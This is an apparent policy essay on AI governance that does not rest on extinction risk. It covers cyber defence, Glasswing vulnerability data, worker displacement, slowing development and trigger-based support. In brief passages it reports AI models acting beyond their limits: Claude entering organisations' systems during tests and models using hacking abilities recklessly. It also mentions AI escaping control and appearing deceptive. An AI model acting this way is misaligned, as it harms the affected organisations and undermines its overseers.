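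### Six policies without the existential term

The table applies the test to six proposals. "Frontier models" are the most capable AI models at a given time.

| Policy | Benefit that remains | Main cost or danger | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income support for displaced workers | Protects people whose work disappears | Higher taxes | Survives |
| Stronger cyber defence | Protects hospitals, banks and utilities | Money and skilled staff | Survives |
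| Incident reporting | Victims and regulators learn of faults sooner | Paperwork, and leaks about unrepaired flaws | Survives |
| Limits on concentrated power | Keeps governments and companies answerable | Some loss of efficiency | Survives |
| Licensing of frontier models | Makes large-scale misuse harder | Less competition | Weakens |
| Halt to development | Less misuse and more time to adapt | Lost benefits and emergency powers | Collapses |

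The case for income support hardly depends on existential risk, because its purpose is to help living people through a loss of earnings. The size of the programme depends on how many jobs AI displaces. A scheme that pays out only when people lose work will cost little if few do.

Setting existential risk aside removes one reason for cyber defence, protection against AI systems that try to escape control, but the threat from criminals and hostile states is enough to justify paying for it. Incident reporting would also still be needed, because the organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests needed to know that this had happened, whatever they thought about extinction. Officials would have to keep some reports confidential until the flaws they described were fixed.

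Even if existential risk is set aside, there is still a case for limiting concentrated power, because ordinary dictatorships are bad and a state can more easily ignore citizens whose work it does not need. The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent would no longer apply. Limits might include requiring a person to approve any use of force by police robots, or banning one company from running most public services. Without extinction to consider, these limits probably deserve a larger share of attention than they get now.

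Licensing is harder to judge. It could still stop criminals from obtaining a model that helps them build a biological weapon, but it also tends to reduce the number of AI companies, which worsens one of the remaining harms. Setting existential risk aside removes most of the justification for licensing every large model in case it turns out to be uncontrollable, but leaves most of the justification for licensing models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests.

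If existential risk is set aside, the case for a long, worldwide halt to AI development fails. A halt would give societies time to adapt, but people would also wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, and governments would need intrusive powers to enforce it. A pause of a few months to repair a known fault could still be justified. This conclusion would not trouble supporters of a halt, because existential risk is their reason for wanting one.

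### What the two camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by two groups of forecasters who disagree sharply about existential risk. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the group published the statement in November.

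It contains eleven points of agreement. Both sides want AI companies to be open about their safety measures and to report incidents, and they want independent auditors to examine models during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think the spread of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyber-attacks. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

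This list overlaps with the policies that pass the test most easily, which is expected if those policies do not depend on a view about extinction. The statement contains no position on income support, licensing or a halt, so it is not evidence of agreement on those.

The two sides also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, both thought its effects would not be normal at all. They expected that it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team barely agreed.

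Events in 2026 have overtaken some of this:

- *New science*: They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In mathematics, at least, the forecast failed more than two years early, when OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the 10,000 agents worked autonomously, though under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.
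- *Long periods of autonomy*: They expected AI before strong AGI to be a tool that could not work alone for long. By late 2026, research agents could run experiments for days without help, though experts rejected the papers they wrote.
- *Strong AGI after 2029*: The *AI 2027* team now expects very capable AI sooner than it did then, so the agreement on this point may no longer hold.

Other forecasts look sound. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and scores have risen at about the pace needed. They also said that in 2029 AI might still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight. Narayanan reported in July 2026 that the reliability of leading agents had improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy had risen sharply. People still do most work, as both sides expected.

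The failed forecasts matter even if extinction is set aside. Auditing bodies and technical teams in government take years to build, and both sides had agreed on them when they expected AI to depend on people until at least 2029.

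## Whether societies can adapt fast enough

Income support, cyber defence and incident reporting help only if they are working before the harm arrives. Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, though usually over decades. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, gives cars as an example. Road deaths rose with the number of cars until about 1970, then fell even as the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving all helped, but people had been dying on the roads for more than half a century before deaths began to fall.

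### From a capability to its effects

Bernardi and colleagues trace the damage from AI through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a way that could do harm. That use may cause an initial harm, which can then lead to wider damage. Prevention acts on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three. *Avoidance* makes potentially harmful use rarer, *defence* makes such use less likely to cause the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the wider damage if that harm occurs.

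One of their examples is *spear phishing*, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. A criminal might use a general-purpose model to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Step | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends AI-written emails to employees | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details hard to find, and prosecute offenders |
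| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones, and discourage engineers from working for that state |

The engineers matter because a buyer often needs knowledge that nobody wrote down. The false documents work only if the company plants them before the theft, so even a remedy can require preparation.

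A hypothetical example shows how the three kinds of measure combine. A company's expected yearly loss is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. With 1,000 attempts, a 0.1 percent success rate and $1 million lost each time, the company expects to lose $1 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts tenfold and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to $20 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy then each halve one of the three numbers, the loss falls to $2.5 million, which is still more than before AI. Getting back to $1 million would require each measure to cut its number by about 63 percent, and by more if AI improved again in the meantime.

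Adaptation therefore has to be continuous. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks, using tests before release, data on how people use AI, and reports of incidents.
2. Work out possible responses and compare their costs and benefits.
3. Put the best ones into practice, measure whether they work, and start again.

The third step can take much longer than the other two. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. Agencies may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to cooperate. The framework helps people find possible measures, but Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that their example measures would work.

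### The adaptation buffer

The faster a capability spreads, the less time a society has to complete the cycle. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, even while the cost of building the best one rises. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

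Toner therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that permanent restrictions would not work against terrorists and criminals, but supports temporary ones that lengthen the buffer, such as companies keeping a new model private for a while. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start work before the capability exists. They could use the time to prepare the operators of power grids, add new defences to common software, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

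This approach can fail in several ways. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might arrive at once, or power companies might need longer to replace old systems than the buffer allows. Toner also doubts that the approach would protect people from an AI takeover. A model that escaped its developer's control could do harm before anyone else had a copy, so there may be no buffer.

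### Cybersecurity in 2026

Anthropic created an adaptation buffer on 7 April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 Project Glasswing partners instead of releasing it to the public (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On 9 June, it released a model of the same class for general use (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

That was only nine weeks later, but the buffer did not end completely, because safeguards in the public model send some requests to a weaker one. The buffer will end completely when anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese company released such a model openly after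 that interval, the buffer would end between October 2026 and April 2027.

Meanwhile, the number of known software flaws has soared. Researchers and companies record them in a public list called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports one count of 48,150 new entries in 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs. The surge should not have surprised defenders, because an industry forum had called 70,000 to 100,000 flaws "entirely possible" for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

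Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed steady. But if the number of recorded flaws doubles while the share holds steady, the number exploited doubles too. The share may also understate the problem. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate it, because the number of recorded flaws grew partly as more organisations gained the right to record them. That change increased the total without giving attackers anything new, so exploitation could get worse while the share stayed the same.

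Google's separate count is smaller but also rising. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The number exploited before the software's maker knew about them rose only from 8 to 11, so most of the increase came from flaws the makers already knew about. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the update fixed, and attack anyone who has not installed it (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

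Attackers can start exploiting software flaws within a day of their publication. On 8 November, VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records, and set up decoy servers in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over 23 days (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). A clinic that installed updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that time.

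### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders are finding software flaws much faster than they are fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public records of the flaws its models had found in open-source software. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of recorded flaws rose by 11,813 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15 to 217.

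Comparing the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates is too harsh, because nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). The records also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products (KIberblick's *Glasswing*, 2026). VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed. But 217 repairs is still less than 4 percent of the confirmed flaws.

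The delay comes mostly from work that people have to do. Somebody has to check that a reported flaw is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Volunteers do much of this for open-source software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and have yet to assess the rest. Better-funded teams can keep up more easily. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has fixed hundreds of flaws found by AI in a single release cycle.

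Organisations are also slow to repair flaws in the systems they use. Verizon found that they had fully repaired only 26 percent of those on the American government's list of exploited flaws, and that repairs were taking longer (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

Some institutions have already changed their procedures. Since October, the curl project has handled minor flaws in public, where more people can help, and kept private reporting for serious ones. In June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to rank repairs by how dangerous each flaw is, based partly on whether attackers can reach the system from the internet and automate the attack. Agencies must repair the worst flaws within three days. These changes came within months, much faster than the response to road deaths. However, CISA's order does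 not cover hospitals or private companies.

The evidence from 2026 does not show whether restricting Mythos Preview worked, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with it in April. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, but they may not have needed the others because they had easier ways in. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the damage, which depends on whose systems the attackers enter and how quickly the victims recover.

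Cybersecurity is also a relatively easy test. The threat is familiar, and AI can help defenders. Once a programmer has repaired a flaw, everyone can copy the repair almost for free, whereas retraining has to be repeated for every clerk.

### Which workers could move to other jobs

Economists often measure a worker's *exposure*, meaning how much of the job AI could do. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) also estimates how well workers could cope with losing that job. Its index covers 356 occupations with about 96 percent of the American workforce. The index combines workers' savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how well their skills transfer to other work (Brookings' *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

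Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Many exposed jobs are well paid, so the people in them tend to have savings and options. But 6.1 million exposed workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have little capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them are women. A government with a limited budget could help them first.

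The result is less reassuring for the other 26.5 million workers than it seems. Ranking above the median means only that an occupation is better placed than most others, and its workers may still struggle to find new jobs. The index also describes occupations on average, so it misses individual circumstances, such as a lawyer's heavy debts. Transferable skills help only if the other job still exists. An accountant could normally become a financial analyst, but not if AI is shrinking both occupations at once.

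The index covers people who lose jobs, but some of the earliest effects may fall on people who never get one. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment fell more for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI than for those in less exposed ones. Young people can retrain more easily than sixty-year-olds, but they have less experience to offer an employer.

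Retraining is the usual remedy, but it takes time to work. In *What Works?* (2018), the economists Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes to help people into work, including training. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the short run and a more positive effect two to three years after people completed them. Programmes that built skills had larger average gains. A clerk who loses her job in 2027 and trains for a year might therefore see little benefit until 2030 or later.

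That evidence predates generative AI and comes from economies where most other occupations were not changing at the same time. American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports mostly did not recover, even when jobs returned to their regions. Retraining may still be worth paying for, especially in short courses tied to vacancies, but it is too slow to be the main protection against a sudden loss of office work. Income support can start within weeks if the law and payment systems are ready.

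### Whether slowing AI buys useful time

If societies adapt slowly, AI companies could give them more time by slowing development. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down.

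The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the new model can benefit from what the company learns. The project's forecasts have changed a lot, but even if this one is too low by a factor of ten, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a month.

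Two or three days is about as long as CISA allows for the most urgent repairs, but it is far too short to train a clerk or rebuild a hospital's network. The delay was not meant to give society time to adapt, however. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, it may protect a later period for adaptation, which would end at once if a thief published a model.

A *waiting period* would give societies more time by barring a company from using a new, more capable model to improve later ones until a set number of days had passed. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that if a 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would add about three and a half to five months before AI could automate nearly all white-collar work. That could be enough time to pass an emergency unemployment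 scheme, but not to retrain the people who need it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement.

Slowing development also does not necessarily lengthen the adaptation buffer. Suppose a hacking capability would appear in January and become widely available in October, which gives a buffer of nine months. If every company slows down by two months, both dates move and the buffer is still nine months. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they already know what to prepare for. If the leading company slows down alone, the capability may appear in March and still spread in October, which leaves seven months. But if that company builds the model on time and shares it with defenders, and everyone else takes two months longer to match it, the buffer grows to eleven months. Delaying wide access may therefore protect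 against misuse better than delaying the research.

### Measuring whether adaptation is keeping up

The number of flaws found or training courses funded measures how much work people are doing, but not whether they are keeping up with AI. Better measurements could be based on the steps from AI's use to its impact.

| Step | Cybersecurity | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Attacks on decoy servers | Tasks that firms have handed to AI |
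| Initial harm | Share of attacks that succeed | Workers who lose jobs, and young people who cannot find a first one |
| Impact | Days that hospitals and utilities are out of service | Displaced workers' earnings two and five years later |
| Speed of response | Time to install a repair, compared with time to the first attack | Time until displaced workers find jobs with similar pay |

If attacks double but hospitals lose fewer days to them, defences and remedies are working. If hospitals lose more days even though they repair more flaws each year, the danger is growing faster than the protection.

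By the speed measure, cyber defence appears to be falling behind. VulnCheck's median time from the publication of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while Verizon found that repairs were taking longer. But security firms measure this differently. Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*), which is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 80 days unless the two firms count different things. Governments would need to choose one definition and keep it for several years. They would also need better data, since CISA's list of exploited flaws contained none of the OpenEMR flaws that attackers were using in November.

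To track how workers adapt, statistics agencies would have to follow individuals as well as regions, perhaps starting with the 6.1 million workers who are exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. If clerks who lose their jobs in 2027 are earning close to their old wages by 2029, the workers who find it hardest to adapt are keeping up.

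## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

A ministry that tracks displaced clerks until 2029 will learn how well they adapted, but too late to help many of them. If it acts in 2026, it has to rely on guesses. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

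*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust to it and those who benefit from it defend it. A school system that replaces half its teachers with AI tutors may discover five years later that pupils are learning less. To reverse the decision, it would have to recruit and train new teachers, and the company that sells the AI tutors would lobby against the reversal.

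Collingridge advised societies to stay able to correct mistakes, which does not require better forecasts. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised equipment. A hospital could follow this advice by using two AI suppliers and keeping some staff who can do the work without either. That would cost money every year, and the advice does not help with steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

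### Whether preparing too much is the cheaper mistake

Many people who favour early action argue that preparing too little for AI would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument in their report for RAND.

If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators may improvise badly. If it does not arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, all of which would be useful in the meantime.

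One argument for waiting is that money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Early regulation can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and hinder defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. People can also justify almost any extra safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

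The arguments for acting early and for waiting are persuasive for different policies. A testing laboratory that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some public money, whereas an unnecessary licensing law could hold back an industry for years. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that would be valuable in many possible futures.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base their strategy on this difference. They want governments to hold off on restrictive rules for now but quickly acquire the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate well later. They doubt that legislators can write good rules for a technology that does not exist yet. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until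 the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth its cost, because so much depends on the transition to transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning. Advocates could claim a 5 percent chance of helping for hundreds of proposals, and a government can't hire the same few experts for all of them. The case for building capacity first is still good, but a government would have to choose among the proposals.

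### When waiting is worthwhile

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. It is the best argument for waiting, but it depends on useful evidence arriving. Nordström argues that more facts will not settle some of the uncertainty about AI, such as what will become possible. A government that delays to learn more may then suffer the harms of delay without making a better decision.

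Suppose a government can build an income-support scheme now at a cost of 12 points, and there is a 40 percent chance that AI will cause mass job losses starting in three years. Those losses would do 10 points of harm in every year without the scheme. If the government waits, it pays for the scheme only if the losses come, but workers then have no protection until the losses are beyond dispute and the scheme is running.

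| If the government waits | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Proof takes one year, and the scheme starts at once | 0.4 × (12 + 10) = 8.8 |
| Proof takes two years, and the scheme starts at once | 0.4 × (12 + 20) = 12.8 |
| Proof takes one year, and the scheme takes three years to build | 0.4 × (12 + 40) = 20.8 |
| The same, but workers later recover three-quarters of their losses | 0.4 × (12 + 10) = 8.8 |

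Waiting is better than acting early if the government learns quickly and can respond at once, or if most of the harm is temporary. Waiting is much worse if the response takes years and the harm lasts. The experience of American workers who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports suggests that harm from job loss often lasts.

The government can also act in two stages. Suppose it spends 2 of the 12 points now on passing the law and preparing the payment system, so the scheme can start as soon as there is proof. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.4 × (10 + 10), or 10 points. This is cheaper than building the whole scheme now and less than half the cost of waiting three years for it.

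### Economic models of an uncertain technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the same choice for a whole technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The best course in the model is to adopt it gradually, starting where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as years pass without a disaster.

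In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that a coming disaster has not struck within the first 20 years is about 37 percent. Two quiet decades therefore reduce the probability that one is still to come to:

0.20 × 0.37 ÷ (0.20 × 0.37 + 0.80) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent

If half of the adopting industries cannot switch back, full adoption is best spread over about 40 years when the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and over almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent a year.

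In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The model measures everything in output, so it gives no special weight to patients who die waiting for a new drug.

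Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax each industry's use of the technology according to the harm that companies ignore. If it can't set a separate tax for each industry, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

All this assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. Suppose AI brings 4 points of benefit a year but has a 50 percent chance of also doing 10 points of harm a year. Using it widely has an expected value of 4 − 5, or −1, in the first year. But society learns during that year whether AI is harmful and continues in the second year only if it is safe,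 so the second year has an expected value of 0.5 × 4, or 2. The total is +1, so society should go ahead even though it expects to lose in the first year. If nobody can reverse the decision, the second year also has an expected value of −1, and full adoption is a mistake.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who does not know what the developer is learning, or how fast. The rule with the best guaranteed result, however the learning goes, combines a fixed fee for doing risky research with a hard limit on how far the research may go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for continuing, so the rule does little to distort its response to bad news. The limit protects society from a developer who keeps going because nothing has gone wrong yet. A tax that rises with the amount of research gives no such protection, and the worst-case losses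 have no bound. If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the limit as its view of the danger changes.

This result assumes that research can't be undone, that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator does, and that the regulator can enforce the limit. A national limit would do little if the developer could move its research abroad.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that people learn about AI both by testing it and by using it. Developers found dangerous hacking abilities by testing models, but Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how recklessly its models might use them. A government could therefore allow early use where it can withdraw the system, as when a tax office uses AI to draft letters. It could require more testing where it can't, such as before the open release of a model with dangerous abilities or before an office dismisses the only staff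 who know how to do the work.

### Matching policies to the evidence

Since different evidence arrives at different times, Sarma and colleagues recommend that each type of policy follow its own.

Security measures have to keep up with what AI models can do, so governments need people who can test new models and access to those models before release. Officials should also ask whether a new ability helps attackers, who may still face practical obstacles. Sarma and colleagues would plan security around the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would be far worse than building the testing facilities too early.

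Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the latest forecast. Research programmes, training and computing facilities take years to produce results, and a government that cut funding every time forecasters changed their predicted dates would waste much of the money.

Governments can wait to provide economic support until they have measured AI's effects, but they have to set up the funds and programs beforehand, because setting aside money and creating benefits that workers keep when they change jobs takes years of legislation and administration.

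An AI agent that can run a company's accounts might also be able to steal from it, so the same test result could concern both a security agency and a labour ministry. The ministry could start checking its payment system when it sees that result, but pay out only when people lose work.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if its AI model gains a certain capability. For example, a company might commit to securing a model against theft if the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) also includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. It presents the approach as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI unnecessarily. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on how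 to respond if it does.

Governments can make similar commitments. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies name capabilities, patterns of incidents and signs of misuse that would automatically trigger tighter access controls, independent review or suspension. For instance, a benefits office could agree to suspend an AI system if appeals overturned more than 5 percent of the system's decisions in a month.

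That office could check its own figures, but a dangerous capability is harder to confirm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies use substantially different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed one. A company also has a commercial reason to decide that its new model falls just short. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to standardize, check and enforce the thresholds.

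Sarma and colleagues doubt that *tripwires*, which would set off a response automatically, work well for AI capabilities. AI has already passed professional examinations and tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, argue about its meaning once AI reaches it, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond. Sarma and colleagues still recommend naming concrete events that should make a government reconsider its assumptions, as long as the response isn't fixed in advance.

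*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same history. It describes conditions for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause now. But such conditions are easy to write in hindsight, and no company had agreed to them. The history therefore shows that people get used to advances that would once have alarmed them, but not that companies would have broken a written commitment.

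An automatic response works best when the measurement is hard to dispute and a false alarm does little damage. Extending unemployment benefit by three months meets both conditions fairly well, but halting a national AI industry meets neither. An alarm about an AI capability should therefore probably lead first to a compulsory review with a deadline, then to a short suspension if the developer can't show that its safeguards work.

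### Support that rises with job losses

Spending on unemployment insurance already rises automatically when more people lose their jobs and claim it. Governments can strengthen this effect by making payments larger or longer-lasting as conditions get worse. A scheme that pays displaced workers $2,500 a month for a year would cost $3 billion if AI displaces 100,000 people and $150 billion if it displaces 5 million. People who doubt that AI will displace many workers can vote for the same law as people who expect it to, since most of the spending happens only if it does.

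Choosing a trigger is difficult. Under a 1970 law, American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits when many insured workers are claiming. The standard trigger requires that at least 5 percent of insured workers are claiming and that this rate is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. This works for a sudden recession. It could miss job losses if AI shrinks one occupation after another while overall unemployment stays low, and it could switch off if unemployment rose and then stayed high. It would also miss young people whom firms never hired, because they usually haven't worked long enough to claim.

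A better design would use several measurements, such as unemployment claims by occupation, the time people take to find work at similar pay, and the share of recent graduates without a job. It should not require proof that AI caused the job losses, because a clerk who loses a job needs the money whatever the cause.

The payment system matters as much as the trigger. During the pandemic in 2020, American legislators considered replacing workers' lost wages in full, but many states' computers could not calculate a separate amount for each person. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which gave many people more than they had earned before. States could have fixed those computers before the pandemic.

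Some proposals vary the type of support as well as the amount. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) offers ideas for further study, on the grounds that neither the company nor outside experts know how AI will change the economy. According to AllMind's summary, the ideas fall into three groups:

- *Modest disruption*: training and tax reform.
- *Moderate displacement*: help designed for workers who lose jobs to AI, and taxes on computing power.
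- *Severe disruption*: more ambitious measures, such as a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund that could give the public a share of AI profits.

Grouping policies this way lets a government avoid paying for the largest programme before it needs one. But the measures for severe disruption may take longest to prepare. A wealth fund that starts buying shares after AI companies have become much more valuable will get a smaller stake for the same money. A government that takes the severe case seriously might therefore create a small fund early and enlarge it if job losses grow.

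Anthropic followed in June 2026 with a fuller American proposal, *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which calls for preparing institutions before disruption, sharing AI's gains widely and modernising the systems that workers rely on. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and that Amodei wanted the government to promise support to people whom AI harms financially. Anthropic profits from the automation it wants governments to prepare for, so legislators should check whether its proposals require enough of AI companies.

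Legislators appear to have done more to require information from companies than to support people's incomes. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and that the European Union has similar requirements. In November 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. The bill would provide better data for a support scheme but would not pay anyone. Brookings describes ideas under discussion in 2026, including more generous unemployment insurance for office workers, taxes on companies' AI use, and public wealth funds. Some of the ideas it describes have the backing of elected officials or candidates.

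### The automation commission of 1964 to 1966

The United States has prepared for automation before. In August 1964, when unemployment was about 5 percent and many people feared that machines would make it permanent, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included union leader Walter Reuther, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., and economist Robert Solow.

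*Technology and the American Economy*, a report from early 1966, concluded that technology was eliminating particular jobs but not the need for work, and that unemployment had been high mainly because total spending had grown too slowly. It still argued that individual workers needed much more protection. It recommended a guaranteed minimum income, public jobs for people who could not find other work, two years of free education after high school, and a national computerised service to match workers with vacancies.

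By then unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, and much of the pressure to act had gone. Congress adopted neither the guaranteed income nor the job guarantee. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate did not.

The commissioners were right about the economy of the 1960s, and a government that restricted computers in 1964 would have lost a great deal for no good reason. But Congress treated protection for workers as an answer to automation, so it lost interest when automation turned out not to be the cause of high unemployment. A minimum income would have cost less in the good years that followed and more when jobs were scarce. If Congress had adopted one and kept it, the policy would also have protected the factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports about forty years later.
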